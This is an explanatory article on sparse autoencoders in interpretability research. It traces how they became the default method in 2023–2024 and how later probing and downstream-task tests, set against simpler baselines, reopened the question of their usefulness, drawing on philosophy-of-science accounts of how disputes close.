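# Reopening of apparently settled questions in alignment research

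## What does it mean for a research question to be settled and then reopened?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into pieces a person can understand. In 2023 and 2024 it became the default tool for this. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority, because SAEs had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests and other groups had reported similarly disappointing results. The announcement, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, did not call SAEs useless, and researchers still disagree about what they are good for.

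Several times in alignment research, people have treated a method or claim as settled, or at least as safe to build on, and later argued about it again. Following these episodes requires some vocabulary from machine learning and from the philosophers and historians who study how scientific disputes end.

### Activations, probes and baselines

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they do not. Interpretability research looks inside a model for the reasons behind its behaviour. A language model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Those numbers have no labels explaining what they do, so a developer cannot look up why a model refused a request or whether it behaves well only while someone is watching.

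Researchers can read a network's activations, the numbers it computes at one layer for one piece of input, typically several thousand for each word or fragment of a word. They usually assume that a concept the model represents, such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction in the space of those activations, and they call such a concept a feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. A latent may or may not match a feature, and researchers have no list of the true features to check it against. Smith and colleagues give this as a reason why it is so unclear how well SAEs work.

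If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, there is an easier way, the linear probe. Suppose a greengrocer wants to pick out ripe melons without cutting them. She measures the weight, colour and firmness of two hundred melons, cuts each one open, writes down which were ripe, and works out how much each measurement should count. From then on she adds up the weighted measurements of a new melon and calls it ripe if the total clears a threshold. A linear probe does the same with activations. For the numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ it computes

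$$s = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n + b$$

and answers "yes" if $s$ is above zero. Training the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the answers fit a set of labelled examples. The labels are the price: somebody has to name the property in advance and collect examples with and without it. An SAE needs no labels, which is a large part of its appeal.

Unlike probes, which only read activations, steering changes them. While the model is running, a researcher adds a chosen direction $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations $a$, so that later layers receive $a + \alpha v$. The researcher then observes what happens to the output.

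To test whether any of this is useful in practice, researchers need a downstream task, which is a task with a measurable result that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. Detecting whether a user is asking for help with something harmful qualifies, but finding an interpretable latent does not. Researchers also need a baseline, the simpler method that the new one has to beat. In this field, baselines have decided the outcome more than once. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly fooled the team at first, when they wanted SAEs to win, and that the advantage vanished whenever they tried hard to find a strong competitor. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for jobs such as spotting poor-quality datasets, where SAEs looked promising until simple methods without them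 did about as well.

An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ in kind from the training data. Suppose most of the greengrocer's ripe melons came from one supplier, who puts a blue sticker on them. If she counts the sticker among her measurements, her rule will work in her own shop but fail in the next town. Smith and colleagues had a similar problem. Their harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets with different formatting, such as ending in brackets, so a probe could have scored well by detecting the brackets. The SAEs helped them find this, which is one of the few points in the method's favour. The researchers cleaned the data, then made the test harder by training on prompts containing some jailbreaks, which are phrasings designed to get round a model's refusals, and testing on prompts containing others. The linear probes still did almost perfectly. Probes built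 on about twenty SAE latents could fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

### How disputes end

In Engelhardt and Caplan's collection *Scientific Controversies* (1987), the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguishes three ways a scientific controversy can end. Dascal reproduces the editors' summary of them in *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics*. Resolution is agreement on the merits, by standards of evidence and argument that the participants accept. Closure, in McMullin's sense, results from something other than evidence, such as state authority, a disputant's pride or laziness, or the loss of a place to publish. Abandonment is loss of interest.

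The categories are distinct, but people disagree about which one a given dispute belongs in. In the 1970s the chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could control or relieve cancer. Two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit. Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards, who study scientific controversies, show that analysts can classify this dispute differently depending on their approach. An analyst who starts from the orthodox medical view will see a resolution, in which the trials refuted the claim and only the persistence of Pauling's supporters needs explaining. An analyst who treats both sides alike will see a closure, in which the Mayo researchers designed the trials around their own ideas of how a cancer drug should work, and Pauling's opponents ended the dispute by denying him a platform and blocking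 further trials.

Tom Beauchamp's chapter in the same collection, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (online 2010), defines closure more broadly, as the end of active dispute over a question for any reason. Beauchamp distinguishes closure by sound argument, consensus, formal procedure, negotiation, and natural death, in which interest fades. This broader definition suits machine learning better than McMullin's because researchers can stop using a method without anyone publishing the case against it, and their reasons may become known only years later, if at all.

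Dascal objects that both lists leave little room for disputes that end without agreement but still teach people something, by clarifying the problem or redirecting the research. He also points out that a dispute can end while its original question stays open. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift partly to explain why similar life forms occur on continents that are now far apart. About sixty years later almost everyone accepted drift, in a much modified form, but the decisive evidence came from magnetism in ancient rocks. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, a longtime opponent who had by then accepted drift, said the fossil evidence was still scanty.

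### Reopening and premature closure

A settled question can be reopened. Kovaka and Novick (2024), in *Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge*, describe an example from evolutionary biology. In 1963 Ernst Mayr wrote that new animal species arise almost exclusively through geographic separation, and that this was "now quite generally accepted". Most biologists did consider the question settled. But two theoretical papers in the 1960s had shown that a species could in principle split without a geographic barrier, though only in a narrow range of conditions, and models in the 1980s widened that range. Later, molecular methods let biologists identify real cases, and the debate shifted from whether this happens to how often. Biologists still consider geographic separation an important way that species form, but no longer almost the only one.

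A question is reopened when it returns to active dispute after being closed. The new dispute need not reverse the earlier answer or reach a verdict of its own. Kovaka and Novick observe that biologists rarely settle arguments about how often a process occurs. Instead, they usually lose interest, often after decades of fighting, which McMullin calls abandonment.

Premature closure is a stronger charge. It means that people closed a question before they had the evidence to support doing so, and judging it requires examining what they knew, or could easily have found out, when they stopped arguing. A later reversal doesn't prove the charge by itself, since people can close a question on good evidence and still be wrong. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, a short book on how scientists choose what to work on, warns against a related mistake, judging old research decisions by present standards.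 Mayr's case shows how hard the judgment can be. One of the two theoretical papers appeared in 1962, a year before his book, so the relevant doubt was already in print. But a model that worked only in unusual conditions gave biologists little reason to think they had missed something important. It seems fair to say that they closed the question a bit early, but whether they closed it prematurely is arguable.

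### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

Much of what looks from outside like scientists' belief is a decision about where to spend time. In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it because it looks promising. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, borrow Peter Achinstein's description of pursuit as stating an idea as precisely as possible, drawing out its consequences, testing them, and trying the idea in new areas, all without committing to its being true or even probable.

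Scientists can pursue a theory for a very long time without accepting it. Whitt (2023 online), in *Theory Pursuit*, describes how chemists for most of the nineteenth century worked on developing John Dalton's atomic theory while saying they were reluctant or unwilling to accept it. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, argues that the phrase "theory choice" hides whether a scientist is choosing to accept a theory or to pursue it. Copernicus, the standard example, had no finished sun-centred astronomy to set against the old earth-centred one. On Lichtenstein's reading, he judged that further repairs were unlikely to make the old system both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by starting from a different idea.

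Scientists have to be able to make such bets on thin evidence. If they worked only on the best-supported ideas, no new idea could gain the support it needs to compete, which Laudan and Rachel Laudan called the problem of innovation. Duerr and Fischer accordingly hold pursuit to looser standards of evidence than acceptance. An analogy or a rule of thumb can be a good reason to try an idea, even if it would be a poor reason to believe it. Two unproven rival ideas can also both deserve work, even if they cannot both be right. The thin evidence for SAEs in 2023 was therefore not a reason to avoid working on them.

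Fischer adds that the same question, whether more investment will pay off or it is time to stop, comes back for ideas that people have already developed for years. Smith and colleagues addressed it in March 2025, when they speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. They said they could imagine returning to SAEs if someone made real progress on the core problems. Their view on investment doesn't settle whether SAEs are useful or overrated.

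### What counts as a case

People who describe a method's "fall" tend to conflate four events that require different evidence. At least three of them have happened to SAEs.

- Evidence refutes a claim. The obvious candidate here is the hope that SAE latents capture a canonical set of the model's true concepts. Smith and colleagues think that current SAEs are clearly far from this. They are also unsure whether such "true concepts" exist at all, so the claim is in bad shape, though "refuted" would be too strong.
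- A method loses to a rival. The linear probe beat the SAE at detecting harmful intent. That result covers one task and the particular SAEs in the comparison, and SAEs could lose there and still be the better tool for finding something that nobody had thought to label.
- A team moves its effort elsewhere. It may do so because of a defeat, but also because of cost or a more attractive project. Smith and colleagues say that their own probing results would not have been enough to make them change course. Negative results from other groups, on probing, on steering and on making models forget chosen knowledge, also counted.
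- A dispute resumes. Researchers publish for and against something that most of them had been taking for granted. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a growing number of negative results as grounds for doubting that SAEs recover meaningful features, and set out to test the question directly.

Only the last of these is a reopening in the strict sense. The others can cause a reopening, follow from one, or happen without any dispute.

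An episode then counts as a case if the record includes evidence from the time that researchers treated the matter as settled or the method as the default, and also documents a later change. The change is usually easy to find, because people announce it. The earlier consensus is harder to establish, because a critic who writes that "everyone used to believe" something has a reason to exaggerate, as does an advocate who writes that everyone now agrees. Mayr's sentence would be shaky evidence on its own, but the later historical account corroborates it. A case that relies only on a critic's word for the earlier consensus is weak and should be labelled as such.

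The SAE episode passes this test, with a qualification. In an earlier progress update, the Google DeepMind team gave its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them, and Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that much of the interpretability community had also invested heavily in SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that researchers had published few negative results on downstream tasks by February 2025. All this is good evidence that SAEs were the default thing to work on, but much weaker evidence that researchers had accepted that SAEs worked.

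## Why did sparse autoencoders become the default interpretability method?

The simplest way to look inside a neural network is to study one neuron at a time. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its output is one number in that layer's activations. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could label them all and see which were active. This nearly works in parts of some image-recognition networks, where some neurons respond almost only to curves.

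*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they learn very little from seeing that it is active. Most neurons in language models seem to be polysemantic.

### Superposition

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. In a space of $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, so that a change along one doesn't affect a reading along another. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore give each of many more features its own direction, provided it can still function with some interference, which means that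 when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. The interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because sparse features are rarely active at the same time.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in very small networks. The team made artificial data with five features of unequal importance and gave the network two dimensions to store them in. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The team said it was very unclear how far these results carried over to real networks, so superposition in language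 models remained a well-motivated hypothesis.

Neurons can also be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. Anthropic's researchers first tried training models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a simple calculation. Suppose one on/off neuron has to help predict the next word in four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is right about A and has to guess among three answers the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two answers, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron. The researchers concluded that redesigning language models would not produce clean neurons,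 and turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the activations $x$ and computes one number for each latent,

$$c_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ is a list of weights, $b_i$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Up to the ReLU this is the same arithmetic as a linear probe, except that nobody has chosen what each latent should detect. A latent counts as active when its number is above zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the latents' directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its number:

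$$\hat{x} = c_1d_1 + c_2d_2 + \dots + c_md_m.$$

Most versions also add a constant here. The number of latents $m$ is normally larger than the number of dimensions, since the aim is to find more features than dimensions.

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make a loss as small as possible over millions or billions of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m).$$

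The first term is the reconstruction error, measured as the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by $\alpha$. Researchers typically fix the length of each $d_i$ at one or build the length into the penalty. Otherwise, training could shrink the coefficients and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

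A case with two dimensions and three features is small enough to do by hand. Say the features are "French", "cooking" and "computer code", and their directions have length one and point 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any of these directions with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is $-\frac{1}{2}$. Suppose the SAE's decoder has exactly these directions, and its encoder is the decoder transposed, so that $w_i = d_i$, with no constants. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tied their encoder to their decoder in this way in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

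If "French" is active with strength 2 in a French news article, so that $x = 2d_1 = (2, 0)$, the encoder's three products are $2$, $-1$ and $-1$. The ReLU removes the two negative numbers, which are pure interference, and the decoder returns $2d_1$, reconstructing $x$ exactly.

A French recipe has two features active at strength 2, so $x = 2d_1 + 2d_2 = (1, \sqrt{3})$. The product for "French" is now $2 - 1 = 1$, because the cooking direction contributes $-1$, and the product for "cooking" is also 1. The product for "code" is $-2$, which the ReLU sets to zero. The decoder returns $d_1 + d_2$, which has the right two features but at half strength, and the squared error is 1. If all three features were active at strength 2, they would cancel and leave $(0, 0)$, the same activations as a text with none of them.

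How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active in 1% of texts, independently of the others, then about 1% of the texts with any active feature have two or more. If each is active in half of texts, the figure is 57%. An SAE like this one would do well in the first case and badly in the second. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so any two directions can be much closer to perpendicular than these, but there are also far more features that can interfere with each other.

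The sparsity penalty is needed because reconstruction alone does not determine which latents should be active. The news article's activations $(2, 0)$ equal both $2d_1$ (French) and $3d_1 + d_2 + d_3$ (very French, with some cooking and some code). Both descriptions have zero error, but the penalty is $2\alpha$ for the first and $5\alpha$ for the second, so training favours the first. The penalty also tends to make SAEs underestimate every active latent, a problem called shrinkage. With $\alpha = 0.4$, for example, a "French" strength of 1.8 gives a total loss of 0.76, while the true strength of 2 gives 0.80. Much of the SAE engineering in 2024 went into removing shrinkage.

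The half-strength recipe is a failure of the encoder. The information is still in the activations, and a more careful search would find it, because $2d_1 + 2d_2$ is the only way to produce $(1, \sqrt{3})$ from two of the directions without negative amounts. Bricken and colleagues tried several such search methods but preferred the cruder encoder, partly because it could handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might find structure that the language model cannot use, whereas a simple encoder resembles the model's own layers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later examined the same trade-off. They discarded a trained SAE's encoder, kept its dictionary of directions, and searched for the best strengths for each input, which let them judge the dictionary separately from the encoder.

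### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

The ingredients of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all existed before 2023. Signal-processing researchers introduced sparse dictionaries in 1993, Olshausen and Field learned one from data in 1996, and a group including Yann LeCun applied the idea to a language model in 2021. After *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on using SAEs to undo superposition. Two papers on SAEs came out within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023.

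In September, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, to test whether the latents were easier to interpret than the directions other methods find. They used an automated score that OpenAI researchers had introduced for neurons. GPT-4 reads a few text fragments that strongly activate a latent and describes what the latent responds to. A second model uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other fragments, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The first five latents from one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so the descriptions ranged from informative to useless. In the early layers, the latents on average scored much higher than random directions and those found by two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank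 with depth, and by layer 4 independent component analysis did about as well. In the last layer the latents were hardly better than the alternatives.

The researchers also tested whether the latents affected the model's output. Given a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". They could change the model's answer by overwriting some latents with their values from a sentence about different people, and this took fewer edits than with principal components. This is evidence that the latents are connected to what the model does, though the test covered only one simple and well-studied behaviour.

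The researchers openly reported that their SAEs missed some of the information in the activations. Substituting an SAE's output for the real activations in one layer of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the model just as uncertain.) They also noted in an appendix that accuracy declined smoothly as they increased the sparsity penalty, with no natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence, well short of proof, that there may be no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts.

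In October, Bricken and colleagues studied a tiny model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents closely. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE trained on a second model, identical except for its random starting point, had a latent whose activity correlated with the first one's at 0.91.

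This was much more convincing than an average score, and anyone could check by browsing the latents online. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the detailed examples, because "Arabic script" is easy to define precisely and "text about fantasy games" is hard. They called the latents "features", as most of the later literature does, but took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

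In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues answered the worry that a method that worked on a one-layer model would fail on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. They found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and transit infrastructure, some of which responded to images as well as text and in several languages. They also found latents related to deception, flattery, bias and security flaws in code, which accounted for much of the safety interest in the work. The team warned against reading too much into these, since a model can represent lying without doing it.

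Scaling up the SAEs left a larger share of their latents dead, meaning that they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE and about 65% in the largest. All three SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave up to 35% unexplained. The abstract of an edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity* posted in May 2026 (Templeton, 2026) also says that the set of features is incomplete and that the team has no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

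OpenAI followed in June with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), which described an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues replaced the sparsity penalty with TopK, a simple rule that keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. This removed the shrinkage problem and let researchers choose the number of active latents directly. With some other changes, it also left only 7% of latents dead in the largest SAE. Reconstruction error fell along smooth curves as the SAEs grew, so researchers could predict how much further it would fall with more computing power. But many latent activations still had no single clear meaning, especially in GPT-4. Gao and colleagues hoped that better techniques and larger SAEs would fix this.

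Later in 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) identify Gemma Scope and a similar effort on Meta's Llama 3.1 as the point when the method spread from the laboratories' private models to open ones.

### What the researchers measured

Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had searched for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working and had "yet to find anything satisfactory". Researchers relied instead on a few imperfect measures.

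- The number of active latents per token, often written $L_0$. Fewer is better, because a person can examine a short list. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs it was below 300 on average.
- Reconstruction error, or equivalently the share of variance explained.
- Loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when it has to run on the SAE's output.
- Automated interpretability scores like the one Cunningham and colleagues used.

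Sparsity and accurate reconstruction conflict, since using more latents makes reconstruction easier. A new kind of SAE therefore counted as an improvement if it had lower reconstruction error for the same number of active latents. This made SAEs easy to compare, but lower error does not guarantee that the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have one latent for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, even though it would reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent.

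Loss recovered sounds closer to what people care about, but the usual way of calculating it is generous. If $\ell$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $\ell_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss when running on the SAE's output, and $\ell_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activations, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\ell_0 - \ell_{\text{SAE}}}{\ell_0 - \ell}.$$

Suppose the normal loss is 2 and inserting the SAE raises it to 2.2. If feeding in zeros instead raises it to 12, the SAE has recovered 98% of the loss. But zeros damage the model so badly that almost any replacement scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, but it looked much worse on a stricter one they also used. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a language model trained from scratch with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

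Automated scores had their own weakness, since a description could score well despite being too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a neuron that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores well for this neuron because the test contains few examples of "stop" in other phrases. They expected this failure to get worse as latents became more specific. Google DeepMind's team found the scores useful but warned that they might introduce systematic biases.

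All of these measures need only a language model, an SAE and some ordinary text, plus a second language model for the automated scores. Nobody has to pick a practical problem, collect labels for it, or test how well a simpler method does. This was partly unavoidable because there was no list of true features to compare with. In 2023 researchers were also mostly asking whether SAEs found anything sensible at all, and looking at the latents was a reasonable first test of that. Gao and colleagues came closest to testing a downstream task. They collected 61 labelled datasets, on subjects such as sentiment and language, and checked whether any single latent could do the classification. The latents did better than the model's individual activation values, but that is a weak baseline because a linear probe can combine all the values at once.

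### Why so many people adopted it

By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all training SAEs on their own models. Templeton and colleagues wrote that scaling SAEs had been "a major priority" for Anthropic's interpretability team since the 2023 paper, and Google DeepMind's team also aimed to scale them. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga recalls that people in the field were really excited about SAEs in 2023 and especially in 2024. He says he did not follow the peak as it happened, but his recollection fits what the labs were writing at the time.

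A count of papers would help here, but there does not seem to be a sound one for these years. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies, but these were selected for a survey, and many date from 2025 and 2026.

Some of the reasons for adopting SAEs were good. Polysemantic neurons were a real obstacle, and the main alternative, building models whose neurons each had a single meaning, had failed when Anthropic tried it. SAEs also needed no labels, which matters for safety because the most worrying behaviour may be something nobody thought to look for. Cunningham and colleagues described a more ambitious hope, called enumerative safety, in which researchers would list all of a model's features and so guarantee that it will not do certain dangerous things. They called this a dream and claimed only a step towards it.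 Finally, SAEs had passed a test of scale. In 2023 it was an open question whether they would work on large models, and eight months later researchers were finding recognisable latents in a commercial one.

SAEs also became the default because they were convenient. Cunningham and colleagues could train one in under an hour on a single GPU. OpenAI released its code, a set of SAEs for the small model GPT-2, and a tool for browsing latents, including those from GPT-4. With these and Gemma Scope, a newcomer could start examining latents without training anything. Progress was also easy to demonstrate, because a researcher could change the architecture, plot reconstruction error against the number of active latents, and see whether the curve had improved. Shu and colleagues list thirteen variants of the basic SAE, including Gated, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Switch. Most of the thirteen were published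 in 2024.

Convenience can be a good reason to work on a method. When experiments are easy to run and tools are shared, more people can find the method's faults as well as its uses, and several SAE variants fixed real defects such as shrinkage. The good reasons seem enough to explain why three laboratories took up SAEs, since it takes little to justify pursuing an idea. They explain less well why so much of the effort in 2024 went into improving reconstruction, which the researchers doing it had said was only a proxy for what they wanted. Templeton and colleagues called their training loss a proxy and had little confidence that it was the best one. Gao and colleagues wrote that much more could be done to learn which measures track usefulness in applications, and to study the applications themselves.

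## What did tests on practical tasks find?

Between October 2024 and March 2025, several groups tested whether SAEs were useful for classifying text, steering models, making models forget hazardous knowledge and finding faults in datasets. SAEs usually performed worse than simpler methods, though they had a few successes. Some of the unfavorable results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem.

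### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task on which they thought SAEs might have an advantage. They did not expect an SAE to beat a linear probe on data similar to the training data, but they thought it had a better chance on unfamiliar data. A linear probe weighs thousands of activation values at once, so it can easily fit accidental patterns in the training set. If latents roughly match the concepts a model uses, a probe restricted to one or a few latents should capture only the most important concepts. The researchers therefore predicted that such a probe would generalise better.

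The task was to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. A prompt kept its "harmful" label even when a jailbreak got the model to comply, so a probe could not succeed just by predicting refusals. The researchers added difficult cases of both kinds to their datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, including harmless requests about alarming text, such as counting its words. This gave them 4,046 training examples, 1,014 similar ones for validation, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples with different sources and jailbreaks. All the probes read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

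They measured AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose a probe scores three harmful prompts at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones at 0.6 and 0.2. It correctly orders five of the six pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is $5/6 \approx 0.83$. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

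The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution, so it put roughly one pair in a thousand in the wrong order. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on up to 50 latents did much better and were nearly perfect on familiar data, but their scores fell more than the linear probe's when the data changed, which was the opposite of the prediction. How much more is a bit unclear, because Smith and colleagues call the sparse probes "distinctly worse" out of distribution in their summary but write in the detailed results that five or more latents mostly closed the gap.

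The team also worried that the test was unfair to SAEs, because the ones they started with, from Gemma Scope, had not been trained on real conversations with the model. So they fine-tuned those SAEs on chat data, and also trained new ones from scratch. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

Another experiment gives a clue to what went wrong. The researchers trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the real activations $x$. The two are lists of the same length, so this probe has as much freedom as the original one and need not make do with a few latents. If it still does worse, the likeliest explanation is that the SAE threw away something useful. These are the drops in performance they measured:

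| SAE | Training data | Held-out data of the same kind | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The drop in AUROC is negligible on familiar data but 0.048 out of distribution, which means ranking about 49 pairs in a thousand incorrectly instead of one.

An SAE can lose information this important and still have a low reconstruction error. If the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts accounts for 0.5% of the variance in the activations, an SAE that ignores it can still explain 99.5% of the variance, and training puts little pressure on it to use a latent for the rest. The experiment doesn't quite prove that the information is gone, though. The reconstruction might still contain a direction that generalises, with nothing in the probe's training data to favour it over one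 that doesn't.

### Would a different task have gone better?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one statement follows logically from another, and whether a place in New York is in Manhattan. Kantamneni, Engels and their coauthors used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. The researchers compared these probes with logistic regression (a standard way to train a linear probe), logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest-neighbour matching, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

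With this many SAEs and tasks, it would be easy to find an SAE that beats the baselines by luck. The researchers therefore used what they call the "quiver of arrows" approach. They imagined a practitioner who trains every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at its test score. They calculated this score with and without SAE probes among the available methods. The difference measures how much SAE probes add for someone who already has the other methods.

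With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and ended up slightly worse off on average. This was no surprise, since an SAE loses some information and a linear probe with enough examples has little need of help. The team then made the tasks harder, in ways they hoped would bring out an advantage for SAEs:

- Scarce data, with anything from 1,024 training examples down to two.
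- Unbalanced classes, with "yes" examples making up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- Noisy labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- Changed inputs, which they tried on eight tasks, for instance by translating the test examples into another language.

When labels are noisy or inputs change, validation data do not reliably predict test performance, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four settings, and they often did worse when inputs changed.

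In one of the failures, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". The SAE had a latent for the phrase, with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The label "living room" would have fit all of the latent's top examples, so a person browsing them would not have noticed the problem with French.

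The setup favoured the baselines in one respect. The team used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and SAEs might have done better at another layer. Changing the layer alone seems unlikely to reverse such a consistent result.

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, published by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues in October 2024, had reported a result more favourable to SAEs. The team trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect prompts related to biological weapons, then tested them on several other datasets. On prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or into computer encodings, a classifier built on SAE latents had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.9 for one built on the activations themselves. Smith and colleagues looked for this kind of generalisation and did not find it. On the dataset the team called "human", however, the activations did slightly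 better. The team asked readers to treat the findings like preliminary results at a lab meeting, and wrote that ordinary activations might be preferable where performance mattered most.

Bricken and colleagues got their gains by recording the highest value each latent reached across all the tokens in a prompt. For the baseline, they likewise took the highest value of each number in the activations. This put the baseline at a disadvantage, because a single number in the activations usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum carries little information.

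Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use the whole prompt and the baseline still read only the last token, they won on 19.6%. When the researchers also let the baseline use the whole prompt, by learning how much weight to give each token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. So more than half of the apparent wins came from a weak baseline. The researchers did not have Anthropic's dataset, and say it may be one of the few on which SAE probes are better.

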